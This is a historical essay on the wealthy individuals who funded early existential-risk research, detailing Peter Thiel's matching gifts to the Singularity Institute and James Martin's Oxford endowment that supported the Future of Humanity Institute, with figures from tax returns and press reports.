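# Early individual patrons of existential-risk research, 2000 to 2014

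## Existential risk as a subject without funders, around 2000

Between 2000 and 2014, much of the money for research on threats to humanity's survival came from a few rich individuals. The best known are Peter Thiel, James Martin and Jaan Tallinn. Each was a patron, meaning that he paid for research from his own fortune, directly or through a foundation he controlled. Thiel supported the Singularity Institute in California, Martin the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and Tallinn the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The usual funders of university research gave the subject very little in those years, and large foundations had not yet taken it up.

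### What the terms mean

The first systematic statement of the idea of existential risk is *Existential Risks*, a paper by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would destroy all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He included cases in which people live on but technological development stops for good. He sorted risks by scope (how many people a risk threatens) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local but terminal for its victims, and an existential risk is both global and terminal.

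Bostrom excluded from his definition disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. These fall under the wider heading of global catastrophic risk, which covers very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, apply that term to anything that could "wreak death and destruction on a global scale", and they note that wars and plagues have already done so more than once. Their rough threshold is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review of the book by the risk researcher Baum (2009). The Second World War easily passes that threshold, but it was not an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition because it did not settle the long-term fate of the species.

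### Who worked on it

People had worried about human extinction long before 2002, but mostly about one cause at a time. Scientists from the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan and others modelled the "nuclear winter" that might follow a nuclear war. NASA ran a programme to track asteroids. Hardly anyone compared the dangers to find the worst and tried to estimate the total risk. Beard and Torres (2024), in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, credit earlier authors but date its start as a unified subject to Bostrom's 2002 paper.

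Those earlier authors were few. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, followed with *Our Final Century* in 2003, and the American judge Richard Posner with *Catastrophe* in 2004. Baum points out that each of these books was the work of one person. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. He gave no count, and the comparison holds only if it excludes nuclear weapons, on which he acknowledged a vast literature, but the complaint was fair for the subject as he had defined it.

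Much of the rest of the thinking went on outside universities, among transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind, including ageing. In *Defining Transhumanism*, the economist Hanson (1998) instead defined transhumanism as the forecast that new technologies will probably change the world so much within a century or two that our descendants will in many ways no longer be human. He then asked why so few people shared that forecast without also welcoming it. This pattern partly explains why the study of existential risk began mostly among enthusiasts for new technology. Around 2000, they were almost the only people who took machine intelligence or self-replicating nanotechnology seriously enough to work through the dangers.

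Hanson had posted his definition to the extropians list, an e-mail forum of the Extropy Institute, a Californian transhumanist group founded in 1992. Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American who had left high school to teach himself, had all joined this community in the 1990s. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce started the World Transhumanist Association. According to Bostrom's essay *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, one of the association's aims was a more academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. A few years later the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, but volunteers did all of its work and it could not employ researchers.

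Bostrom's volunteer association had started an online journal, and his 2002 paper, which founded the field, appeared there even though he was teaching at Yale around the time he wrote it. The acknowledgments show how small the circle was. Bostrom thanked Hanson, Leslie, the Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković and Brian Atkins, who had helped Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute. He had presented an earlier version at a meeting of nanotechnology enthusiasts in Palo Alto.

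### Why ordinary funders did not pay

Sandberg later worked at FHI for about eighteen years and wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). In it, he explains that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home. He says FHI had none of these when it started.

The subject had little prestige. The people most interested in it were also known for their interest in cryonics, and Sandberg remembers "sneers of derision" at many of FHI's topics. Its track record consisted of a few books. Nobody could say how a funder would tell whether a project had made extinction less likely, and even the best-known estimates of the risk were personal judgements. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and Rees gave civilisation about even odds of surviving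 the century, a figure that Beard and Torres consider of little scientific value. The subject also drew on philosophy, physics, biology and computer science, so a committee from any one of these fields could reasonably regard most of an application as outside its remit.

Sandberg is an insider who presents this as common knowledge and lists no failed applications, but one piece of evidence supports him. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union funded ENHANCE, a project on the ethics of improving human abilities, and FHI carried out part of it. A public funder was therefore willing to pay some of the same unusual people, at the same new institute, to work on a neighbouring topic. That topic could pass as bioethics, which already had long-established departments and journals, so the obstacle to funding existential-risk research seems to have been the subject more than the people.

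Bostrom had given his own reasons for the neglect in 2002. Many of the gravest risks came from technologies that researchers had only recently begun to understand, the work was unavoidably speculative, and people dislike thinking hard about depressing topics. He added that protection against existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including people not yet born, whether or not they have paid, so each potential funder has a reason to let others pay. Insurers pay for research on disasters, but they have little reason to fund research on extinction because, as Baum remarks, nobody would be left to collect. Ordinary charity was not much more promising, since existential risks cause no visible suffering now and Bostrom expected donors to get less of a "feel-good dividend" from reducing them than from other causes.

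A new subject needs paid work to build up a record, but funders want to see a record before they pay. Rich individuals who find the argument convincing can pay without seeing one, because they answer to no committee.

### What kind of money, and how much

The terms of a gift mattered as well as its size. A recipient may spend unrestricted money on any of its work, while project money comes with a topic and a list of results that the recipient has to deliver. A university group can run on project money alone, but the funders then have a large say in what it studies. According to Sandberg, FHI's staff in the early years sometimes had to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". He reprints an online comment in which the institute blamed a shortage of private donors. Without them, it said, FHI had to "chase academic funding pots", and the resulting work was less relevant to the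 problems its staff thought important. The comment was partly a plea for donations, so the institute had a motive to say this, but FHI's large early output on human enhancement fits the description.

The sums were small. In its first years FHI employed a director and three researchers. Martin's school at Oxford provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. The EU project also met some of the costs, so a group of that size probably cost somewhat more, perhaps £250,000 to £300,000 a year with overheads. Bostrom had written in 2002 that a million dollars "could currently make a vast difference" to the amount of research on existential risks, but would have no noticeable effect if spent on world peace. At mid-2000s exchange rates, a million dollars would have funded a group like the early FHI for about two years.

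### The patrons and their institutions

Peter Thiel is a German-born American investor who co-founded the online payments company PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002. In 2004 he became the first outside investor in Facebook. He gave to the Singularity Institute, partly by matching other donors' gifts. According to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's tax returns until 2006 gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It turned only gradually to the dangers of unfriendly AI. In January 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

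James Martin was a British information-technology entrepreneur who wrote more than 100 books, many of them about computers and the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million to set up the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School. The journalist Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes the gift as the largest in the university's history up to then. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), directed by Bostrom, was a small part of the school and received a small part of the money.

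Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then the internet telephone service Skype. His fortune came from Skype, which eBay bought in 2005. He founded CSER with Rees and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, and provided its seed money. He also gave to the Singularity Institute, so the patrons' circles overlapped.

The main events of the period are these:

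- **July 2000:** Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute.
- **March 2002:** Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks*.
- **2005:** Martin makes his gift to Oxford, and FHI opens with funding for three years.
- **2006:** Thiel begins to support the Singularity Institute.
- **July 2008:** Bostrom and Ćirković publish *Global Catastrophic Risks*. FHI holds a conference on the subject the same year, with Yudkowsky among the speakers.
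- **2011:** FHI holds its first conference devoted to artificial intelligence and obtains a second large round of money from the Oxford school.
- **2012:** Price, Rees and Tallinn announce CSER. (Some chronologies give 2013, the year after the announcement, as the date of its launch.)
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI in January. Martin dies later in the year.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the risks of machines far more intelligent than people.

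Elon Musk later donated to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, made AI safety one of its focus areas, and it went on to become FHI's most important funder.

It is hard to know how much the early patrons' gifts changed, because the work cost so little. A whole institute could run on a few hundred thousand pounds a year, so one patron could determine whether it existed, but many other people could have afforded to fund it instead. Thousands of people in Britain and the United States had the means to pay for an institute like the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. How much the actual gifts mattered depends on whether any of those people would have wanted to fund one.

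## Matching gifts: Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute

### The founders' money

The founders of the Singularity Institute, Brian and Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, seem to have funded it themselves at first. It started taking donations from the public in April 2001, after obtaining tax-exempt status, according to the online chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The founders wanted to build what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a machine that could improve its own intelligence and would keep goals compatible with human welfare. The "singularity" in the name is the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast for people to follow.

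How much the Atkinses gave is unclear. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of donors of $5,000 or more, does not name them, but it covers only people who wish to be on it. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the institute's Form 990s, the yearly tax returns that US non-profits have to make public. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), posted online by an outsider who was deciding whether to donate, goes through the returns for 2002 to 2009. Until 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary, and according to the returns, no public funds went into these grants, because he was also an officer. Insiders therefore presumably paid for his research, and the Atkinses, as the other two founders, are the obvious candidates.

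The institute was tiny in these years. It filed the short tax return for small charities until 2004, and in April 2003 it told supporters it still needed an executive director and some bright programmers. It hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004. From July to October of that year, its appeal for a research fellowship raised $35,000, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the organisation. In February 2005 it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area.

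### The first match, 2005 to 2006

Peter Thiel's first known gift to the institute came at the end of the same year. It was a matching gift, a promise to add a set sum for every sum that others give, up to a cap. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 Thiel added one dollar for every dollar that anyone else gave, up to $100,000. Other donors reached the cap, so the institute took in $200,000 in two months. (Accounts of the drive put its size at either $100,000 or $200,000, depending on whether they count both halves.)

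A match is partly a way for a patron to test whether anyone else cares about the cause, since he pays only as much as other people do. It also helps the institute attract donations, because the institute can tell each donor that a dollar given before the deadline will bring in two. The other donors' $100,000 was almost three times what the 2004 appeal had raised. The match was not the only reason for the increase, since the institute had also moved much closer to people with money and an interest in computers.

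On 13 February 2006, six days before the drive closed, Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers. The institute had said it would spend the money on more full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford University. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped the institute set up the conference, the first Singularity Summit, which took place on 13 May 2006. Thiel also took part in the conference.

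### The 2007 pledge

On 10 May 2007 the institute announced a second and larger drive, a $400,000 "matching challenge". Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported that Thiel was backing it and that the money would fund a long-term research programme on safe, self-improving AI. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, reprinted part of the appeal, in which a donor, evidently Thiel, pledged $200,000 in matching funds and a further $50,000 if other donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days. The terms of the first match had not rewarded speed.

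The pledge was therefore worth up to $250,000, but *SIAI—An Examination* lists only $125,000 from Thiel in 2007. It gives no reason for the difference, but two are plausible.

One possible explanation is that the match did not fill. A matching pledge is conditional, so a charity leaves it out of its accounts until other people's gifts have triggered it. On this reading, other donors had given $125,000 in qualifying gifts by the end of December, and Thiel had matched them. But two other large donors, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra, gave $75,000 and $123,000 in the same year, and their combined $198,000 would almost have filled a $200,000 match. The explanation works only if their gifts did not count towards the match, and they may not have. The appeal included thanks to "matching fund donors" in the plural, and Live Forever Club's profile *Thiel Foundation* describes Thiel's contribution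 as half of $400,000 in matching funds. If the $400,000 was the size of the matching fund and not of the whole drive, somebody else put up the other $200,000, which is almost exactly what Cartmell and Zahra gave between them.

Thiel may instead have paid in instalments. His recorded $125,000 is exactly half of $250,000, the most he had promised, so he may have met every condition and paid the rest in 2008. But 2008 was the only year between 2002 and 2009 in which the institute spent more than it took in, which does not rule out a second payment but gives no sign of one. Without a record of the payments, $125,000 is the safer figure for what Thiel gave in 2007. The $200,000 or $400,000 in many accounts is what people promised.

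The figure for the first match, Thiel's 2006 gift, also calls for caution, though an error there would matter less. *SIAI—An Examination* takes it from a conversation with the institute, not from a tax return.

### Gifts in 2010

In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff about their work and finances. According to his published notes (Karnofsky 2011), the staff put income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. These were rough figures given in conversation, and the notes do not include the terms of the gift.

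Some of the money may have come through "Breakthrough Philanthropy", an event that Thiel held in San Francisco in December 2010. He invited wealthy people from the technology industry to hear from eight non-profits, including the Singularity Institute. His foundation would match whatever guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation per guest. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimated that about 200 people came and that Thiel could owe up to $1.6 million if all of them gave the maximum to all eight groups. Each group could then have received at most $200,000 from Thiel, and the true sums were surely much lower, since few guests would give the maximum to every group. The match rewarded groups for attracting many donors, but the cap meant that it did not encourage large individual gifts.

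By this time the institute was running matched drives with other backers too. Donors whom the institute did not name offered a $100,000 match that filled just before its deadline in early 2010, as comments under the forum post *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge* show. Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans backed a drive the following winter, and about twenty people put up the matching money for another in the summer of 2011. Thiel was not among them, although the institute quoted him in the appeal.

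### Three dollars for one, 2013

Thiel's most elaborate match came in the winter of 2013, after the institute had changed its name. MIRI set out the terms in its announcement:

- Thiel would match every donation made by 15 January 2014 dollar for dollar.
- He would add three dollars for every dollar from a "new large donor", meaning someone whose past gifts to the institute came to less than $5,000 and who now gave or pledged $5,000 or more.
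- He would pay no more than $250,000 in total.

Some details made the $5,000 threshold easier to reach. A donor could pledge $834 a month for six months, and the whole pledge counted at once. Money from an employer's matching scheme also counted, which brought the donor's own share down to $2,500. MIRI also accepted Bitcoin and pointed out that it had recently jumped in value.

A first-time donor who gave $4,999 would bring in $4,999 from Thiel, for a total of $9,998. One who gave $5,000 would bring in $15,000 from him, for a total of $20,000, so the one extra dollar that reached the threshold would bring MIRI about $10,000 more. Someone who had already given $5,000 in earlier years got the ordinary rate, however much they now gave.

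The higher rate also changed how much the cap would yield. If new large donors give *y* dollars and everyone else gives *x*, Thiel owes *x* + 3*y* until that sum reaches $250,000. With only ordinary gifts, other people have to give $250,000 to reach the cap. With only three-to-one gifts, $83,333 is enough. Once the match is full, the donors' own money comes to $250,000 minus 2*y*, so MIRI ends up with less in total the more of the match goes to new large donors:

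| Who gives | Donors' own money | Thiel's match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary donors only | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Ten new large donors at $5,000 each, the rest ordinary | $150,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| New large donors only | $83,333 | $250,000 | $333,333 |

MIRI had reason to want terms under which a full match brings in less, because the first row was never realistic. It told donors that it did not expect to reach the cap without heavy use of the three-to-one offer, and its previous winter drive shows why. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reports that donors then gave $115,000, which other backers matched in full. The drive took 45 days and ended on 20 January, although the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) had set the deadline at 5 January. If donors had given $115,000 again in 2013 at the ordinary rate, Thiel would have owed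 $115,000 and kept the other $135,000. At three to one, nine new large donors giving the minimum, $45,000 in total, would bring in that $135,000.

Ten donors took up the three-to-one offer. According to MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013), the drive reached its cap three weeks early, and MIRI credited the offer, which had worked "even better than we hoped". MIRI did not publish how much the ten gave, but the terms imply that they gave or pledged at least $50,000 between them. All donors together therefore contributed at most $150,000 of their own money up to the cap, and the drive's total, including matching funds, was between about $333,000 and $400,000.

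Part of that success came from the matching ratio, since a match that pays three dollars for one reaches its total faster even if it persuades nobody to give more. The donors' own share was between $83,000 and $150,000, compared with $115,000 the winter before. The ten people are better evidence that the offer changed behaviour, as MIRI called that number uncommonly high. Some of them may have had other reasons to be generous in December 2013, since the price of Bitcoin had risen severalfold that autumn and MIRI's supporters included early owners of it. Still, a match aimed at new donors of $5,000 makes sense even if it is expensive, because some of them will give again.

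### Whether the matches added money

MIRI told donors that the match was a chance "to double or quadruple your impact". That is true only if Thiel would otherwise have kept the money. If he would have given MIRI $250,000 anyway, each dollar from a donor added only one dollar to MIRI's funding.

GiveWell stated the test that same month in *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities*, which discussed a match by Good Ventures, a foundation GiveWell advised, for a charity that gives cash to poor households. GiveWell acknowledged that many matches mislead donors, but argued that this one did not, because there was a real chance that donors would leave some of the match unclaimed, and the charity would not receive that part. A donor to the Singularity Institute had raised the issue earlier, during the summer drive of 2011, by asking what the twenty backers meant to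 do with the money if nobody matched it. Another donor replied jokingly with a plan to spend any unclaimed share on a party.

The test is hard to apply to Thiel because donors claimed all of his match in 2006 and again in 2013, so nobody found out what he would have done with a remainder. Only the 2007 drive might show this. If the $125,000 in the tax return reflects a match that did not fill, Thiel did hold money back, and the condition was real. But the $125,000 may have been an instalment, in which case the drive would not show whether the condition was real.

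The sums raise some doubt about whether the matches changed how much Thiel gave. He promised up to $250,000 in 2007, gave $250,000 in the year before February 2011 and offered $250,000 again in 2013. This may be a coincidence, but he seems to have had a rough idea of what the institute was worth to him in a good year. If so, he would probably have given most of the money without the matches, which mainly added donations from other people. Thiel gave between $475,000 and $600,000 through the three drives, depending on what he paid for 2007. That is roughly a third of the $1,627,000 that MIRI credits to his foundation.

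A cap adds a further complication for the individual donor. Suppose that a match is going to fill by the deadline whatever one person does. A $100 gift then brings in nothing extra from the patron, because it only claims match money that somebody else's gift would have claimed a few days later. If the donor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the drive will fall short, the gift brings in an expected $20 from the patron, and its total value to the charity is $120 and not $200. In the winter of 2013 the cap filled with three weeks to spare, so an ordinary donor who gave in the first week probably did not increase what Thiel paid. (MIRI then sent latecomers to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that it had helped to start, so some of the enthusiasm may have ended up there.)

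Matching does affect other donors, but the effect is easy to overstate, because a match can bring a gift forward without making it larger. The institute ran a matched drive at least once a year from 2010 to 2013, so a regular supporter could wait for the next one. Carl Shulman, who had worked at the institute, raised a version of this problem in a comment on GiveWell's post. He liked offering a higher rate to new large donors, because it spent the patron's money on the people a match is supposed to attract. But he warned that donors who came to expect such offers might save up small gifts until they could make one large enough to qualify. Drives also did not fill automatically. A forum post from late December 2011 was titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011).

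Even if Thiel would have given the same sum without a match, his matches brought in small gifts that made it easier for the institute to accept his money. To remain a public charity, an American non-profit of this kind normally has to draw at least a third of its support from the public over several years. Gifts from any one donor count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the total, so small gifts count in full. If an organisation receives $2 million over the period and one patron gives $1 million of it, only $40,000 of his money counts, and the charity needs about $627,000 in countable support from other sources. The institute once told its donors that it was running short of public support and that small donations allowed it to accept more from its largest supporters.

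### Salaries and visiting fellows

The published terms of the drives did not tie Thiel's money to a particular project. The institute announced what it hoped to do with the money, but in practice the gifts were unrestricted and went into the same account as everyone else's, so it is only possible to say what the institute as a whole spent.

The institute spent most of the money on staff. It paid its officers salaries from 2006, and spending on their pay jumped that year, when donations also rose sharply. For 2008 it planned to spend about $391,000, just under half of it on research and the rest on outreach, administration and running costs. By February 2011, according to Karnofsky's notes, Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, $50,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. These four salaries totalled about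 $226,000, slightly less than Thiel had given over the previous year.

The next largest item was the Visiting Fellows Program, which began in 2009 and cost around $15,000 a month. Fellows lived and worked at the institute for a few weeks or months. They received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. The results from 2009 were mostly conference papers and talks, such as Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", presented at a European conference on computing and philosophy, and a paper by Peter de Blanc on whether an idealised AI could calculate the expected value of its actions. The staff told Karnofsky that the programme had almost paid for itself because some visitors became donors. It was also the institute's main way of finding new researchers.

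In November 2009 Willey, then an intern, discovered that a former contractor had been embezzling from the institute. The reported loss was $118,803, almost as much as Thiel's recorded gift for 2007, and the institute later recovered part of the money through the courts. Willey became chief operating officer in spring 2010.

### The Singularity Summit

The institute held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. The conference at first cost its donors money but later became a source of income. The second summit took place over two days in September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, with Thiel as master of ceremonies. *SIAI—An Examination* gives 2008 as the first year the institute charged for entry, but the announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), offers tickets at $50. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial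 Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the audience at about 600. Even if all of them paid, tickets brought in no more than $30,000. The institute reported a cost of $101,577, so donors and any sponsors had to cover at least $70,000.

The Summit's finances improved as the institute charged more and found sponsors. The conference was held in San Jose in 2008 and New York in 2009. By 2010, when it returned to San Francisco, it made a small surplus. The institute's programme income, all of which then came from the Summit, was $158,891 that year, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. It rose to $282,134 in 2011. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) claimed about 1,000 attendees a year and coverage in *Time*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*.

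In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation that ran courses on new technology for executives and entrepreneurs. It set aside most of the proceeds for a future "Friendly AI team". ProPublica's data show income from the sale of assets of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. The institute had little else to sell, so most of this probably came from the Summit, although donated Bitcoin may account for part of the second figure. If the price was near the combined $698,000, it was several times Thiel's first match of $100,000, which had helped to pay for the first Summit. Six years of staff time and ticket sales had also gone into the conference, so the price was not a return on Thiel's money alone. Still, it is unusual for a donor to help a small research charity create something it can later sell to pay for research.

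### Thiel's reasons

Thiel explained his support briefly at the time. In the 2007 appeal, the donor, evidently Thiel, called the ideas of a singularity and of Friendly AI "powerful, but more importantly, relevant now", and praised the institute for "unique contributions to these critical areas of knowledge". The institute's 2011 appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, quotes Thiel as interested in "facilitating a forum" for "substantive research" on how to make AI friendly to humans. Neither statement mentions human extinction, but both suggest that he expected very capable machines and wanted serious people to think about them early.

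The other groups at Thiel's 2010 event also suggest that he was funding a set of ambitious technology projects that established funders ignored, including research on the dangers of AI. They included the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build self-governing communities at sea; the SENS Foundation, which studied ways to reverse ageing; and Humanity Plus, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. Fight Aging! had observed in 2007 that the Singularity Institute shared major donors and volunteers with the Methuselah Foundation, another anti-ageing charity. Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) describes Thiel, who set up his foundation in 2006, as a donor who "crafts his gifts to make a point". A public match suits such a donor better than a private gift because he can use it to show other rich people what he thinks they should fund.

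Thiel's name had some value to the institute apart from his money. When Karnofsky said in 2011 that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute's mission, the staff named Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest supporters. Karnofsky replied that he already knew about Thiel, but that talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

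## Endowment and term grant: James Martin and the Future of Humanity Institute

Thiel's matching donations brought the Singularity Institute money one fundraising drive at a time. James Martin's 2005 gift to Oxford was far larger, and it was an endowment, which the recipient invests so that the yearly return funds an activity indefinitely. Martin endowed the Oxford school rather than the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The school then funded FHI with a term grant, which the recipient has to renew or replace after a fixed number of years.

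Martin founded the school and Bostrom founded FHI with a small part of the school's income, but people confused the two organisations from early on. In October 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, gave Martin its annual award for the achievements of "his Future of Humanity Institute". KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation names James Martin 2007 Guardian Award Winner* (2007) also lists FHI among the organisations he had founded.

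### James Martin

Martin was born in 1933 in Ashby-de-la-Zouch, in the English Midlands. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), he studied physics at Oxford on a scholarship, joined IBM early in his career and was known as an expert in complex systems by the 1960s. Campbell-Kelly (2013), in *James Martin obituary*, traces his fortune to bestselling computer textbooks, seminars for executives and a large IT consultancy. His best-known book, *The Wired Society*, came out in the late 1970s and described how computer networks would change everyday life. In 1997 he bought an island in Bermuda.

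Martin had already paid for one Oxford institute, the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, which opened in 2004. The idea of a whole school came from a meeting in Bermuda in about 2002 with John Hood, who later became Oxford's vice-chancellor. *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* (Garner, 2005) reports that Hood acted on the idea as soon as he arrived in Oxford.

Martin thought that university researchers had become too specialised. He told Garner that when he was a student in the 1950s, Oxford encouraged people to attend lectures outside their own subject, and that students now worked on one subject "desperately trying to get good grades". He had spent much more of his life in America than in Britain, but he said he had not chosen an American university because he expected the Americans to look for technological solutions. He wanted researchers to consider the human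 side of the problems as well.

In 2006 Martin set out his views in *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, which proposes solutions to 17 interlocking "megaproblems", ranging from climate change and terrorism to nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. A blog of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, suggested reading the book as a "blueprint, or guiding manifesto" for what he was doing at Oxford. On that reading, human extinction was one worry among many. Some of the other subjects he wanted the school to study, such as ageing populations and the future of work, are not global catastrophic risks.

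### How large the gift was

The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*, published in June 2005, reported that the £60 million would be invested to give the school about £3 million a year in perpetuity. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) gave the sum as £60 million or $100 million. At that summer's exchange rate of about $1.80 to the pound, $100 million was about £55 million, so at least one of the figures is rounded. Later accounts, including Ough's, put the gift at more than £70 million.

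The difference seems to come from the exchange rate. The pound fell sharply in the financial crisis, and people who wrote about the gift afterwards converted the same $100 million at the new rate. In March 2009 Martin promised Oxford another $50 million, and newspapers again gave the sum in pounds. Garner (2009), in *Tycoon gives Oxford £36m to tackle threat of climate change*, and Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, used different rates for it, and either rate can be applied to the 2005 gift:

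| Source | Sum as reported | Dollars to the pound | $100 million at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinnessy, August 2005 | $100 million = £60 million | 1.67 | £60 million |
| Garner, March 2009 | $50 million = £36 million | 1.39 | £72 million |
| Newman, April 2010 | $50 million = £32.6 million | 1.53 | £65 million |

The best figure for Martin's original gift is $100 million, worth between £55 million and £60 million at the time. The figure of "more than £70 million" comes from converting the gift at the March 2009 exchange rate. Oxford had announced four years earlier that the money was invested, so the later rate is a poor guide to what the university received. Garner's 2009 article also puts the original gift at £100 million, which looks like a mistake for $100 million. Campbell-Kelly's total of $150 million includes the 2009 pledge.

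The yearly income of £3 million is 5 per cent of £60 million. To pay that out for ever without losing value to inflation of 2.5 per cent, the fund would have to earn 7.5 per cent a year on average. Large university funds have managed this over long periods, but not every year, so the £3 million was more of a planning figure than a guarantee.

### The hub and its institutes

An Oxford press officer told Guinnessy that the school the money created was "a virtual school in a way" because it had no real physical base. CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from the European Union's research information service, describes the plan for the school as a hub with changeable spokes. The hub would consist of a director, a few administrators and about ten James Martin Fellows from inside and outside the university. The spokes were research institutes,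 each with its own subject. Some, like the Environmental Change Institute, existed before the gift.

All but one of the institutes received three years of funding based on project outlines "with clearly defined objectives". The exception was Martin's earlier Institute for Science and Civilization, which had a permanent income and was supposed to bring the others' work together. When an institute's term ended, the school could spend the same money on another subject. This suited Martin, who wanted the school to keep up with new problems for a century, but it meant the institutes had to start looking for their next funder almost as soon as they had hired anyone.

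In 2009 the school described its support for interdisciplinary programmes as "seed funding", meant to start research that others would later support. The Oxford Martin School now requires that the research it backs could not have happened without its help. If the school had applied that test strictly in the early years, a group that found other funders would have weakened its own case for renewal.

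Ian Goldin, an economist who had advised Nelson Mandela, became the school's first director in September 2006. Times Higher Education's *The developing world must have a central say on climate change* (2006) listed the school's subjects as environmental change, ageing, immigration and rapid technological change. The school had about ten institutes that year and fifteen by March 2009. They worked on subjects including stem cells, oceans, armed conflict and cancer therapy, and FHI was one of the few not based on a laboratory science or an established policy field.

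### How Bostrom reached Martin

Bostrom had come to Oxford in 2003 on a two-year fellowship in the Faculty of Philosophy. In Ough's account, he learned of Martin's plan from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement. Bostrom hoped the plan could include his own subjects, and he made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

Oxford liked to seat donors beside interesting academics at dinner, and according to institute lore, Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism at one of these dinners. An FHI veteran whom Ough does not name said Martin was "blown away", but Ough warns that the anecdote is second-hand. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and he insists that there was no single turning point.

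Martin's own statements make a sudden conversion over dinner unlikely. At the launch he already spoke of "risks and problems which could threaten the future of humanity itself". Garner lists nanotechnology and cheap miniature weapons of mass destruction among Martin's predictions from 2004, and these were close to Bostrom's concerns. Bostrom may have persuaded Martin that Bostrom was the right person to study such things, or that they belonged in a philosophy faculty, but Martin already knew that new technology could be dangerous.

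The date of the decision is uncertain. The launch reports in The Independent and CORDIS do not mention Bostrom or FHI, and CORDIS's three example institutes dealt with the mind, ageing and the environment. But the philosophy faculty interviewed Anders Sandberg for a post in July 2005, weeks after the launch, so Oxford had probably agreed to the institute by then or was close to doing so. FHI's first achievements report covers the period from November 2005, and Sandberg started work in January 2006.

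Martin remained involved after the founding. Sandberg writes that his role "cannot be overstated", because he also argued for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research. Sandberg worked at FHI throughout those years, so his account is better evidence than the dinner story, although people who write an institute's history tend to be generous to its funder.

### FHI's share of the money

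The school extended FHI's first three-year term, and the £1.3 million it paid between 2006 and 2012 comes, over seven calendar years, to

£1,300,000 ÷ 7 ≈ £186,000 a year,

or about 6 per cent of the school's £3 million. If the payments covered only six full years, the figures are £217,000 and 7 per cent.

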